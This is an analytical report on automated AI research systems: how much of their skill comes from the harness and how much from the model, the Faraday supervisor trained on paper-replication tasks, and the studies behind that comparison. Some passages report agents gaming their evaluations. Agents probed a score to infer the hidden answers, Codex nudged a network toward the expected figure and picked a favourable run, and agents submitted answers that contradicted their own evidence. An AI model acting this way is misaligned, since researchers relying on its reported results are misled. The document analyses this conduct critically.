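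Some teams of agents also work to improve a score. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses eight agents that start from a published machine learning paper and try to beat its results. They succeeded for 105 papers, in about five hours each. One agent is meant to check whether gains are real and block false ones, such as those from leaked test data. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also divides the work by role and has an outside program measure every result.

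### Trained supervisors

A trained supervisor such as Faraday reads the state of the project and tells the inner model what to do next. The judgement comes from the supervisor's weights, though people still choose the training tasks and the reward. Co-Scientist's supervisor agent is a general-purpose model following a prompt, so it doesn't count as a trained supervisor.

### The substitution test

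A demonstration of one of these systems runs everything at once, so it is hard to tell where the ability comes from. One way to find out is to change one part at a time. Let P(S, M) be how well a supervisor S and an inner model M do together on some research task with a fixed budget. Keep the supervisor and replace the model with M′, then keep the model and replace the supervisor with S′, and compare the losses:

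Loss from changing the model = P(S, M) − P(S, M′)

Loss from changing the supervisor = P(S, M) − P(S′, M)

If replacing only one of the parts causes a large loss, the ability depends mostly on that part, and if replacing either one does, the ability depends on the two working together. The replacements have to be reasonable, since a model that can't write code would make any of these systems fail without showing anything about taste.

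*CodeEvolve* (2025) comes close to a full test of a search loop. It ran an open-source loop like AlphaEvolve's with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, and again with Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 models. The problems involve packing shapes into a space. Circle packings are scored by the sum of the circles' radii, so higher is better, and hexagon packings by the side length of the containing hexagon, so lower is better.

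| Problem | Loop with Qwen3-Coder-30B | Loop with Gemini 2.5 | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.63597 | 2.63586 |
| 32 circles in a square | 2.93956 | 2.93950 | 2.93794 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.36339 | 2.36583 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons | 4.02786 | 3.93794 | 3.93009 |
| 12 hexagons | 4.01092 | 4.00001 | 3.94191 |

Changing the model makes almost no difference for circles in a square, and at most about 2% on the other problems. But small differences matter in these problems. The record for 12 hexagons was 4.000 before AlphaEvolve, so the loop with Gemini roughly matched the old record and the loop with the small model fell short of it.

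*CodeEvolve* also kept the small model and removed parts of the loop. On the 32-circle problem, only the full loop beat AlphaEvolve. On the 26-circle problem, a naive version needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full one. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) tried a different loop on autoresearch's task, with the same type of chip and five-minute limit. Karpathy's loop reduced the prediction error from 1.007 to about 0.977 and then stalled, while the loop in *Large Discovery Models* reached 0.934. On tasks like these, a competent but modest model can do well inside a good loop. Removing the score would do far more damage than either change, because the loop would have no basis for choosing what to keep.

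A supervisory system still needs its inner model to propose ideas worth scoring. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours to improve scientific machine learning models. It then repeated the experiment with the agent limited to tuning existing settings, using a standard search algorithm to choose the values. Tuning alone recovered only a small fraction of the gains. On one benchmark, the restricted agent scored 4.6, while the unrestricted agent scored 64.4 after using its knowledge of the subject to change what the model was trained to minimise.

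Newer loops also rely more on the model. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of samples from small models and did no better with larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues found that it improves with the underlying model. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents describes NVIDIA's AVO system, which goes further by replacing the single proposed edit with a coding agent. The agent can test a change, diagnose why it is slow and try again before the loop scores it.

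Role-based teams probably depend more on the inner model. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with single models, which had no supervisor, on 15 difficult biomedical goals. Co-Scientist eventually got the highest Elo ratings, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek's R1 were competitive with far less computing. Changing individual roles also had an effect. For instance, letting the critic search the web stopped the team from inventing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. A model awarded the Elo ratings, so a smaller test with human judges is more reassuring. On 11 problems, experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses without knowing which system had written each one.

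The AI Scientist offers the best comparison for the effect of changing the model, though it is a workflow that also relies on its models to judge ideas. Lu and colleagues ran it with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Paper scores rose steadily, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation. An automated reviewer gave these scores, but it agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other.

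In Co-Scientist the same model proposes, criticises and ranks, so a weaker model makes all three worse, whereas a scoring program works equally well whichever model wrote the code. Most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested judged research proposals no better than chance, and a tournament judged by such a model would produce a ranking close to random. Holding more rounds averages out random mistakes but not a consistent bias towards the wrong kind of proposal.

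### When one model fills every role

If the supervisor and the workers are copies of one model, upgrading the model upgrades both. The supervisor's judgement then comes from general-purpose weights, and the harness contributes only the instructions and the division of labour. One could find out which job needs the better model by putting an old model in charge of a new one and then swapping their roles.

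Anthropic's agent teams are of this type. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000 without active human intervention. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, which is a demanding test, but it means the agents' work could still be checked.

A later team produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic used a general-purpose internal model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, in a harness based on Claude Code. The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that two members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built with two other researchers. Prove2Me breaks a proof into linked statements that many agents can work on at once. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last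 Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof has no gaps and relies only on the standard axioms of Lean, the proof-checking language.

The agents didn't have to devise a proof strategy, because their plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. Lean also checked their work, so the run needed less research taste than its size suggests. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's point that this is verification and not new mathematics.

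Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers had more freedom. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem mentioned earlier, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 in five, for about $18,000.

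The model behind these agents designed and interpreted the experiments, and no supervisor told the agents what to do next. In early trials, agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than without one, because the sequence pushed them into full training runs before they had tried an idea in a small test. People did give each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few methods and got worse results.

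The score was sometimes a poor substitute for judgement. Some agents worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

It can also be hard to say who wrote the supervisor. In *Meta-Harness*, Haldar describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes a harness, tests it on a benchmark, reads the records of what went wrong and writes a better one. Its harnesses beat the best handmade ones in text classification, mathematics and programming. When the harness runs, the judgement is in its code, but a general-purpose model wrote that code, guided by a benchmark score.

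### A specialised model from a general lab

In April 2026 OpenAI, which also makes general-purpose models, released GPT‑Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of laboratory research skills. Its biggest gain was in designing DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments, and it had no advantage on the remaining five tasks.

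Like SAIL, GPT-Rosalind doesn't direct another model. The closest thing to a supervisor in the release is a separate plugin, which OpenAI calls an "orchestration layer" for broad, many-step questions. It connects a model to more than 50 databases and tools. Only approved organisations can use GPT-Rosalind, but anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's general-purpose models.

A specialised model can therefore come from a lab. Karpathy's autoresearch comes from outside the labs, but it works with whichever general-purpose coding agent the user chooses. The Fermat proof used a lab's general-purpose model together with an outside team's specialised platform. So whether labs or outsiders end up selling the best research systems won't prove whether general-purpose weights were enough.

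### Can a harness supply judgement at all?

Some sceptics think no harness can turn a model that is poor at research into a good researcher, and that only a better model would help. They argue that the most important thinking in research goes into choosing a hypothesis, designing a test that would settle it, and working out what the result means. Good researchers can't fully explain how they do these things, and papers rarely record them, so a programmer has nothing to write into the harness. The sceptics also argue that a harness can only draw out ideas the model was already reasonably likely to have, because finding a very unlikely one would take far too many attempts.

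The usual reply is that most research combines existing ideas, often in ways that look obvious afterwards. A model that can search far more papers and try far more combinations than a person may not need much taste.

How well this works depends on the number of attempts and on whether there is a way to recognise a success. If 1% of a model's ideas are good, 300 independent attempts will include at least one good idea about 95% of the time. If only one idea in a million is good, running a million five-minute experiments would take nine and a half years on one chip, or five weeks on a hundred. That might be worth paying for if a reliable score could be used to pick out the successes.

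When there are too many ideas to test, something has to pick out the good ones. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If three out of 300 ideas are good, it will approve about 62, of which only two or three will be good. Someone still has to test dozens of bad ideas, which may be practical if each test takes five minutes but not if it takes five months.

Robin shows how retrieval can help research by connecting published findings. Its first successful drug came from a literature search that included a single paper on the drug's effect on the relevant cells. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed this kind of drug for dry macular degeneration on those grounds, although the research in that paper was arguably the hard part. Such connections can go unnoticed for years. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, for example,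 but took another ten years to discover that it protects hearing.

Experiments also give a system information that was in neither the model nor the harness. Robin, for example, suggested ripasudil only after it had the first results. This weakens the claim that a harness can only draw out what the model already contains. Experimental results still need interpretation, as the gap between Finch's 7.5-fold increase and the human analysts' 1.75-fold increase shows.

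Wen and colleagues suggest that if only results matter, researchers may need diversity more than taste. Their experiment supports this, since assigning different directions improved the results without changing the model. But the experiment had a score to separate good ideas from bad, and they give a reason not to rely on the score alone. A search that uses only scores may abandon a good approach because one training run failed for a trivial reason, whereas a model can read the logs, fix the settings and try again.

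The sceptics underestimate how much a harness can affect hypotheses, because retrieval and enforced variety can change which ones a model considers. Their argument is stronger for interpretation, because every harness described here relies on a model, a person or a score to interpret ambiguous results.

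## Faraday, a small model trained to direct a larger one

On 14 August 2026, Falck and colleagues at Inherent, a London company, published the most direct test so far of a trained supervisor. To make Faraday, they took a model with 27 billion weights and trained it to do research by directing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they estimate is at least a hundred times larger. In their tests, the pair did better than either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 working alone.

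### Redrawing a missing figure

To train a model this way, Falck and colleagues needed hundreds of problems that call for judgement but have a known result to compare against, so they used replication. Each task gives an agent a published paper with one figure removed but its caption left in, and the agent has to reproduce the figure by running the experiments behind it. The collection, called Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers published between the 1990s and 2026. The other 68, which Faraday never trained on, come from papers that apply AI to subjects such as chemistry, materials and weather forecasting.

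The agent has an hour to work and a seventh of a GPU. Many of the original experiments used far more, so it has to decide what to cut. It might train a smaller model or use fewer datasets, as long as the experiment still tests what the original did. The agent may use the internet, but it may not download the original paper, use code written for that paper or invent data. It submits the figure, a write-up and the full history of its code.

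Falck and colleagues argue that filling in what a paper leaves out takes the same kind of exploration as open-ended research. Inherent co-founder Edward Hughes similarly told TechCrunch that many doctoral students start by replicating papers, according to IT之家's *小模型赢了GPT-5.5！这家初创公司有点东西* (2026).

The resemblance is only partial, because someone else has chosen the question and the caption describes the result the agent should find. Most of the papers are well regarded and highly cited, so the agent can usually assume the effect exists. The agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't assume that, and they did badly at telling a failed idea from a poor test of it. Replica mainly measures whether an agent can design a small experiment that still bears on a claim, and whether it notices when the experiment has gone wrong.

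### Giving orders to Codex

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Its standing instructions describe it as a researcher, not a coder, and forbid it to write code itself. To get something built, it runs a small script that passes a written request to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Codex works on the same files but can't see the task or Faraday's reasoning, so each request has to include the information Codex needs. Codex then writes and runs the code, and Faraday gets back a transcript of the commands, outputs and messages, with the time each step took. Faraday reads the transcript and decides what to request next.

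Faraday can set a deadline for each request, and it can continue the last Codex session, start a new one or run several at once. The instructions recommend many small requests, because a mistake in one big request takes a lot of work to correct. Faraday decides when the work is finished.

Falck and colleagues call this arrangement "coding agent as a tool". The harness is fairly thin. It specifies which model writes the code and includes some general advice, such as planning first and dropping an approach that isn't working, but it doesn't determine which experiments to run. Training changes only Faraday. Inherent can use GPT-5.5 but can't alter its weights.

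### How the training works

No program can tell whether a replication is good. A figure may look right because the agent drew it to match the caption, and an honest small-scale experiment may produce a figure that looks different from the original. Falck and colleagues therefore had a model grade each attempt against a rubric. An automated process writes a separate rubric for every task, explaining what the figure is meant to show and describing work that would deserve a low, middling or high score. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, reads the attempt and scores it on five things: how the figure looks, whether it reproduces the claim, how faithfully the agent implemented the method, how much experimental work the agent did, and its scientific integrity.

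One rubric, for example, covers a figure from a 2002 paper comparing two designs of a neural network with memory. An agent gets 0 for implementation if it trains only one of the designs. If it trains both but shows the difference at only one setting, when the paper's point was the trend across settings, it gets 0.5 for the claim as long as it admits the limitation.

The judge doesn't always give the same work the same score, so training uses the average of three separate readings as the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Falck and colleagues also tried a simpler judge with one set of instructions for every task, but it needed eight readings to be as consistent as the rubric judge was with three.

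Faraday makes eight separate attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. Suppose that, after averaging, the eight scores are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Each attempt's advantage is its own score minus the average of the other seven:

Advantage of the best attempt = 0.7 − (2.5 ÷ 7) = 0.7 − 0.357 = 0.343

Advantage of an attempt that scored 0.4 = 0.4 − (2.8 ÷ 7) = 0

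Advantage of the worst attempt = 0.1 − (3.1 ÷ 7) = 0.1 − 0.443 = −0.343

Training shifts Faraday towards the attempts with positive advantages, and the two that scored 0.4 have no effect. Some versions of this method also divide the advantages by the spread of the scores, which changes their size but not their order. Comparing attempts within the group matters because tasks differ in difficulty, so a score of 0.5 may be excellent on one figure and poor on another.

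But attempts are long, averaging about 50 turns in the later part of training, each with some reasoning and an action. If every turn in the best attempt got the same advantage of 0.343, training would encourage turns that wasted half an hour as strongly as the decision that rescued the experiment. So the judge also divides the credit among the turns.

Suppose the best attempt had only three turns, of 200, 600 and 200 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The judge gives half the credit to the first turn, in which Faraday noticed that Codex had tested the wrong thing, and a quarter to each of the others. The training program scales these weights to average 1 per token, which makes them 1.67, 0.83 and 0.83 and keeps the overall size of the update the same. Multiplying by 0.343 gives 0.57 for each token in the first turn, twice the 0.29 for each token in the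 others. In a below-average attempt, this calculation discourages the heavily weighted turns most.

The judge gave more credit to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, and to turns in which Faraday handed work to Codex. This weighting also kept the training stable. When Falck and colleagues continued training a late version of Faraday with equal credit for every turn, its scores collapsed after about 50 steps.

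Each training step used ten tasks, or 80 attempts, and the final version of Faraday came after 659 steps. Training therefore took about 53,000 attempts, more than 200 at each of the 242 training tasks. To save money, most of the training used GPT-5.4 mini as the inner model and allowed only half an hour per attempt. Training switched to GPT-5.5 and the full hour after step 382. The three readings and the weighting of turns were added after about step 490, so only the last quarter of the training used the full recipe described here.

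### The results

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Every agent got the same materials, one hour and the same share of a GPU. Each made eight attempts at every task, which the rubric judge scored. Faraday's average score was higher than both rivals' on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. On the science tasks, it beat them by 6% and 8% on average.

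The 73% figure comes from the training tasks. Faraday had attempted each of those more than 200 times, with feedback, while the systems it was compared with had not practised on them. The figure therefore shows that the training worked, but not that Faraday is the better researcher.

The 60% is better evidence because both the papers and the fields were new to Faraday. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks. With 68 tasks, chance could move the result by about 12 points either way, and somewhat more because some tasks share a paper. That still leaves Faraday well above a third, although it won by small margins.

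To find out where the advantage came from, Falck and colleagues changed several parts of the system. Arranged by who directs and who does the coding, their comparisons look like this:

| Supervisor | Inner model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Faraday | GPT-5.5 | Highest average score |
| The same Qwen model before training | GPT-5.5 | Lowest score of all the agents |
| None | GPT-5.5, with improved instructions | No real gain over GPT-5.5 with ordinary instructions |
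| Faraday partway through training | GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4 mini | Higher score on the science tasks |
| None | Qwen, trained to do its own coding | Lower scores than Faraday's, then collapse |
| GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | No reported run |

The second row shows that the gain came from the training rather than the harness. Before training, Qwen had the same harness, but putting the small model in charge of the larger Codex produced worse results than Codex achieved alone.

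The third row shows whether better instructions could have had the same effect. Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's instructions 24 times, after reading earlier attempts and the judge's comments on them. The final version is long and specific. It includes, for instance, a complaint that agents hand in their work with more than 40 of the 60 minutes unused, much as the OpenClaw agents underused their budgets. The rewrites did not make Codex meaningfully better, so pointing out these mistakes is apparently not enough to stop GPT-5.5 from making them.

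The comparison was not quite even, because the rewriting drew on fewer than 2,000 attempts and Faraday drew on 53,000. Instructions are also only one part of a harness. A program that rejected any figure submitted before the fiftieth minute, or a separate critic that could send work back, might have worked where a written complaint did not. The experiment shows that this kind of prompting falls short, but it did not test more elaborate harnesses.

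The inner model mattered too. Falck and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to do everything itself, without a coding agent. After the same number of steps, it scored lower than Faraday, even though it had an hour for each attempt and Faraday had half an hour. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps. They take this as a sign that a model of this size has a lower ceiling when it must also write the code. They may be right, but because the run collapsed, it's unclear how high a stable one would have scored.

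The fourth row is the most encouraging for a specialist. A version of Faraday that had directed only GPT-5.4 mini got better results with GPT-5.5, without further training. It had learned more than how to handle one coding agent, so a company might not have to retrain its supervisor whenever a lab releases a better model. But GPT-5.5 is also better than GPT-5.4 mini when nobody directs it. Estimating a supervisor's lead time would require knowing how much Faraday adds to each model, and the experiment compares only the combined results.

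### Whether people agree with the judge

Faraday was trained on 53,000 attempts scored by one judge, and the same judge scored the contest it won. Its lead may come partly from better science and partly from learning what this judge scores highly. The failed attempt to improve Codex's instructions counts a little against the second explanation, since those instructions also drew on the judge's comments. More important evidence comes from two studies in which Falck and colleagues asked people to rank attempts without telling them which agent had made each one.

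In the first, 19 people with suitable expertise gave 76 rankings, each covering six attempts at one of ten tasks. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A tau of 0.19 means that two rankings put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
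|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and rubric judge again | 0.66 | 83% |
| One person and another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric judge's verdicts are much more consistent with each other than with those of experts. When the two judges disagreed about a pair of attempts, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, a difference that chance alone could explain (p = 0.109). These results support the claim that the judge leans slightly towards the experts' view. This is weaker than what Falck and colleagues wrote when announcing the work, which was that their human study validates that the judge "captures the research taste of experts".

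In the judge's favour, the study deliberately used the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, which are probably harder to judge than most. No judge can agree very closely with people who don't agree with each other, and the researchers who scored proposals for Anthropic's TASTE benchmark also disagreed with each other before they talked through their differences. A judge that is sometimes wrong can still be useful in training as long as its errors are random, but high agreement between its own readings can't show that they are.

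In the second study, 11 people gave 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex. They placed Faraday above Claude 80% of the time, above Codex 88% of the time, and above both in 29 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. Every attempt came from a set in which the judge had already put Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both rivals, and 18 of the 29 tasks were training tasks. Both facts could help explain why the result looks much stronger than the first study's.

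When the judge rates Faraday clearly better, people usually agree. Falck and colleagues say their design can't show whether people would prefer Faraday in general. A random sample of attempts would have been more informative. A matching set in which the judge had put Claude or Codex 0.2 ahead would also have helped, because people might have rejected those verdicts more or less often.

Two tasks show how Faraday's approach differs from that of Codex alone. One asked for a figure in which trained networks generate a regular rhythm, and training failed at first in both attempts. When the Codex session under Faraday tried setting the network's weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Codex alone used the starting weights and an added training signal to push the network towards the answer, then picked a version that happened to show the right result.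 In a science task on predicting the forces between atoms, Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each dataset size and reported the spread, while Codex alone ran each size once.

A supervisor is supposed to add this kind of judgement. But Falck and colleagues looked for examples where Faraday won by the largest margins. Across all the training tasks, the judge rated Faraday about level with Claude on faithful implementation and scientific integrity. Faraday's lead came from doing more experiments, reproducing the claims better and drawing figures closer to the originals. There is therefore little evidence here that Faraday is more honest than Claude, though it may well be more thorough.

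Researchers who wrote four of the original papers also reviewed what Faraday had done with their work, and their comments were mixed. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", but there was also a complaint that the problem Faraday had selected was "probably too easy".

### Beyond one-hour replications

Inherent wants to go well beyond copying figures and have people work alongside agents that improve themselves as they tackle hard scientific problems, according to The Next Web. Falck and colleagues ran a few small tests of whether Faraday's training carries over to anything larger or newer.

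For one test, Opus 4.8 rewrote ten papers to describe results that nobody had published. Half of the 20 resulting tasks kept the original claim but changed the dataset, and the rest kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of the 20 tasks. Falck and colleagues suggest that Faraday innovates better than a frontier model in a weak sense, but say they never checked the judge against people on tasks like these.

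High scores on the second half of those tasks are also hard to interpret. One task asks for a figure showing that a correction step in Adam, a standard training method, is unnecessary, but the original paper found that leaving the step out can make training unstable. If that paper was right, a careful agent should fail to produce the figure and say so. Faraday might have scored well by doing that, or by finding settings in which the false claim appeared to hold, and the count of wins doesn't distinguish between the two.

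In another test, Faraday and Opus 4.8 had up to eight hours and eight high-end GPUs, enough to repeat the original experiments at full scale. Faraday scored higher on average and won five of eight tasks. If the two were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five tasks more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that Faraday is better. The test mostly shows that Faraday can keep working for longer than it did in training.

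Falck and colleagues also traced how Faraday's score rose during an attempt, although Faraday couldn't see the score, and concluded that it had learned to value discoveries for their own sake. That is a lot to conclude from this evidence, because they took the best of eight attempts at each of nine tasks and plotted the best score so far, which can never go down.

More training tasks would be easy to find. Falck and colleagues estimate that papers from three machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 a year. Some of those papers' results will be wrong, a problem the present set has largely avoided by using well-regarded work. A bigger set would need a judge that recognises when a result can't be replicated, and an agent that tests each result thoroughly before reporting a failed replication. That would bring the training closer to open-ended research, which involves dropping bad ideas.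 For now, Faraday's failure to replicate a paper's results is weak evidence against them, because Faraday has also failed on several papers whose results its makers trust.

### The missing frontier supervisor

Falck and colleagues report no experiment in which GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 does Faraday's job, directing Codex with the same instructions and the same ban on writing code. This is the biggest gap in the case for trained supervisors, because Faraday differs from its rivals in two ways. It has had special training, and it reviews another agent's work without a context full of half-finished programs and error messages. Either difference might explain why it catches mistakes that Codex misses when working alone.

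If GPT-5.5 directing a second copy of GPT-5.5 matched Faraday, the division of labour would be enough to explain Faraday's results. Anyone could then get the same benefit by giving a general-purpose model a page of instructions, and the research judgement would come from that model's weights. If GPT-5.5 did no better as a supervisor than alone, the training must have taught Faraday something that frontier models lacked. The result could also fall between these two. Untrained Qwen did badly as a supervisor, but that is weak evidence of how a far more capable model would do.

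A second comparison would be with GPT-5.5 itself, trained on Replica or something like it with the same kind of rubric reward. OpenAI could do this training, but Inherent cannot. Falck and colleagues point out that nothing in their method requires the supervisor to be the smaller model, and they expect that starting from a model ten times larger would give Faraday much stronger foundations. They leave open whether scientific judgement will eventually need a model as large as the one that does the engineering. Faraday shows that a small model can learn some of this judgement, at least for replication, but not that a large one would fail to learn it from the same training.

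The rival models were also no longer the newest when the results came out. Falck and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5 to label turning points in Faraday's attempts, but they report no score for it as a competitor. By December 2026 nobody outside Inherent appears to have repeated the experiment or tested Faraday against a later model. Inherent built the tasks, the judge and the agent, and it has investors to convince, including Nvidia's venture arm, according to The Next Web. Hughes told TechCrunch that how Inherent built the system was more interesting than its win over frontier agents, which seems a sensible emphasis. The method might still work with newer models, but the published scores can't show whether Faraday would still beat them.

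## How much performance comes from the model and how much from the harness

Falck and colleagues changed the parts of one system a few at a time. Broader studies run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks and measure how much the scores vary with the model and with the harness. Several such studies published in 2026 got very different results. In one, the harness accounted for 1.5% of the variation that the analysis could explain. In another, changing the harness raised one model's score from 56% to 84%. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, harnesses and tasks.

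### Three models, two harnesses, eight fields

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In four of them, including molecular simulation and operating an atomic force microscope, the agent mostly had to carry out a known kind of procedure. Three others were hypothesis-driven, meaning the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution, what structure a molecule had, or how a network of resistors was wired. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between. Every task had a checkable answer, which a program scored, but in the hypothesis-driven domains the agent had to choose its own tests along the way.

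The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both harnesses were simple loops. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text, and the harness picks out the requests. In structured tool calling, the model sends the requests separately in a machine-readable form.

The team also gave each model a set of questions testing the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires. They used the answers to estimate each model's abilities, then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from those abilities, the task, the harness and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. Each model had a separate ability estimate for every domain, so the 41.4% is not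 purely the effect of swapping one model for another. But the harness share stayed below 4% in all eight versions of the analysis.

The agents' reasoning was often poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of traces, which are the records of what an agent wrote and did. In 68% of them the agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it, and in only 26% did it revise a belief after a result contradicted it. In one trace, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, and then guessed at structures without consulting the list. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote that the molecule must therefore be wrong, and later submitted it anyway. (The appendix puts the rate of ignored evidence at 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, so the exact figure is less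 certain than the general pattern.)

To see whether more help would fix this, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run before letting the agent continue. In domains with a known procedure, replaying just the first one or two steps of a successful run improved results. In the harder domains, including identifying ions and molecules, success rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

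The paper concludes that better harnesses alone cannot repair these failures and that training has to target the reasoning itself, which is more than its evidence supports. The labelled traces all came from ReAct, so they can't show whether agents would ignore less evidence under another harness. When experts annotated traces from both harnesses by hand, they counted 240 explicit planning statements by Claude under ReAct and 34 under structured tool calling, so switching between even these two similar loops changed how often Claude stated its plans.

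Replaying a trace also gives the agent more to read without making it test a hypothesis or blocking an answer that contradicts the data, as a thicker harness would. In the ion and molecule tasks, starting from the late steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. That is another reason to try a harness that forces restarts, which the study didn't test. The team acknowledges that it left out planners, debates between agents and other elaborate designs, and that its scores show only what minimal harnesses achieve.

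### Why the share depends on the options

A variance share describes the set of models and harnesses in a study. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a factor has two equally common levels, each level lies half the range from the mean, so the variance is the square of half the range.

Suppose that switching between two models changes the score by 40 points and switching between two harnesses changes it by 5, whichever model is inside. Ignoring differences between tasks:

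Variance from models = 20² = 400

Variance from harnesses = 2.5² = 6.25

Harness share = 6.25 ÷ (400 + 6.25) = 1.5%

If a second team tries a more elaborate harness and finds a range of 20 points, the variance from harnesses becomes 10² = 100, and the harness share is 100 ÷ (400 + 100) = 20%. The share can also rise without any change in the harnesses. If the two models differ by only 10 points, a harness range of 5 points gives a share of 6.25 ÷ (25 + 6.25), also 20%.

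The calculation by Ríos-García and colleagues includes task differences and uses the odds of success instead of percentage points, but its result also depends on which models and harnesses are compared. Their models were released more than a year apart, which widened the gap between models, and their harnesses were two versions of the same basic loop, which narrowed the gap between harnesses. Someone choosing today between two leading models and a dozen very different harnesses is in almost the opposite situation.

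An average can also hide a harness effect that differs between models. None of the eight versions of the analysis allowed for this. Averaging the published scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty shows what they missed:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

The choice of harness hardly affects the scores of two of the models, but it changes GPT-OSS's score by 28 points. On one task, building a model of a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS scored 0% in one harness and 100% in the other. The difference probably has more to do with formatting than scientific judgement, since 41% of GPT-OSS's traces contained malformed responses, and a harness can't carry out requests it can't read. Even so, the harness changes which model ranks higher, with GPT-4o well above GPT-OSS under ReAct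 but well below it under structured tool calling.

### Large harness effects on checkable tasks

The idea that a harness can matter as much as a model comes largely from programming. Guo and colleagues trace the first experimental evidence to SWE-agent, a 2024 system that substantially raised a model's score on a set of real software faults by redesigning how it viewed and edited code, without changing the model itself. A 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 33% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified with light effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% with more. Labs have since trained models heavily on this kind of work, so these gaps can't show how much a harness adds today.

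Starace (2026) registered predictions before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a newer comparison. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. Each question has a known answer, so a program can score the responses. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first harness was ReAct. In the second, one copy of the model planned, another acted, and a third reviewed the answer and could send it back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh context.

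The scores on the 86 harder questions were:

| Model | ReAct | Plan, act, review | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

These figures leave out runs that broke down because Anthropic's service returned an error code its own software couldn't read. Counting those runs as failures narrows the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out seems fairer, but it would overstate the performance of the two planning harnesses if the error occurred mainly on difficult questions.

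Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so the paper concludes that the harness's effect will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

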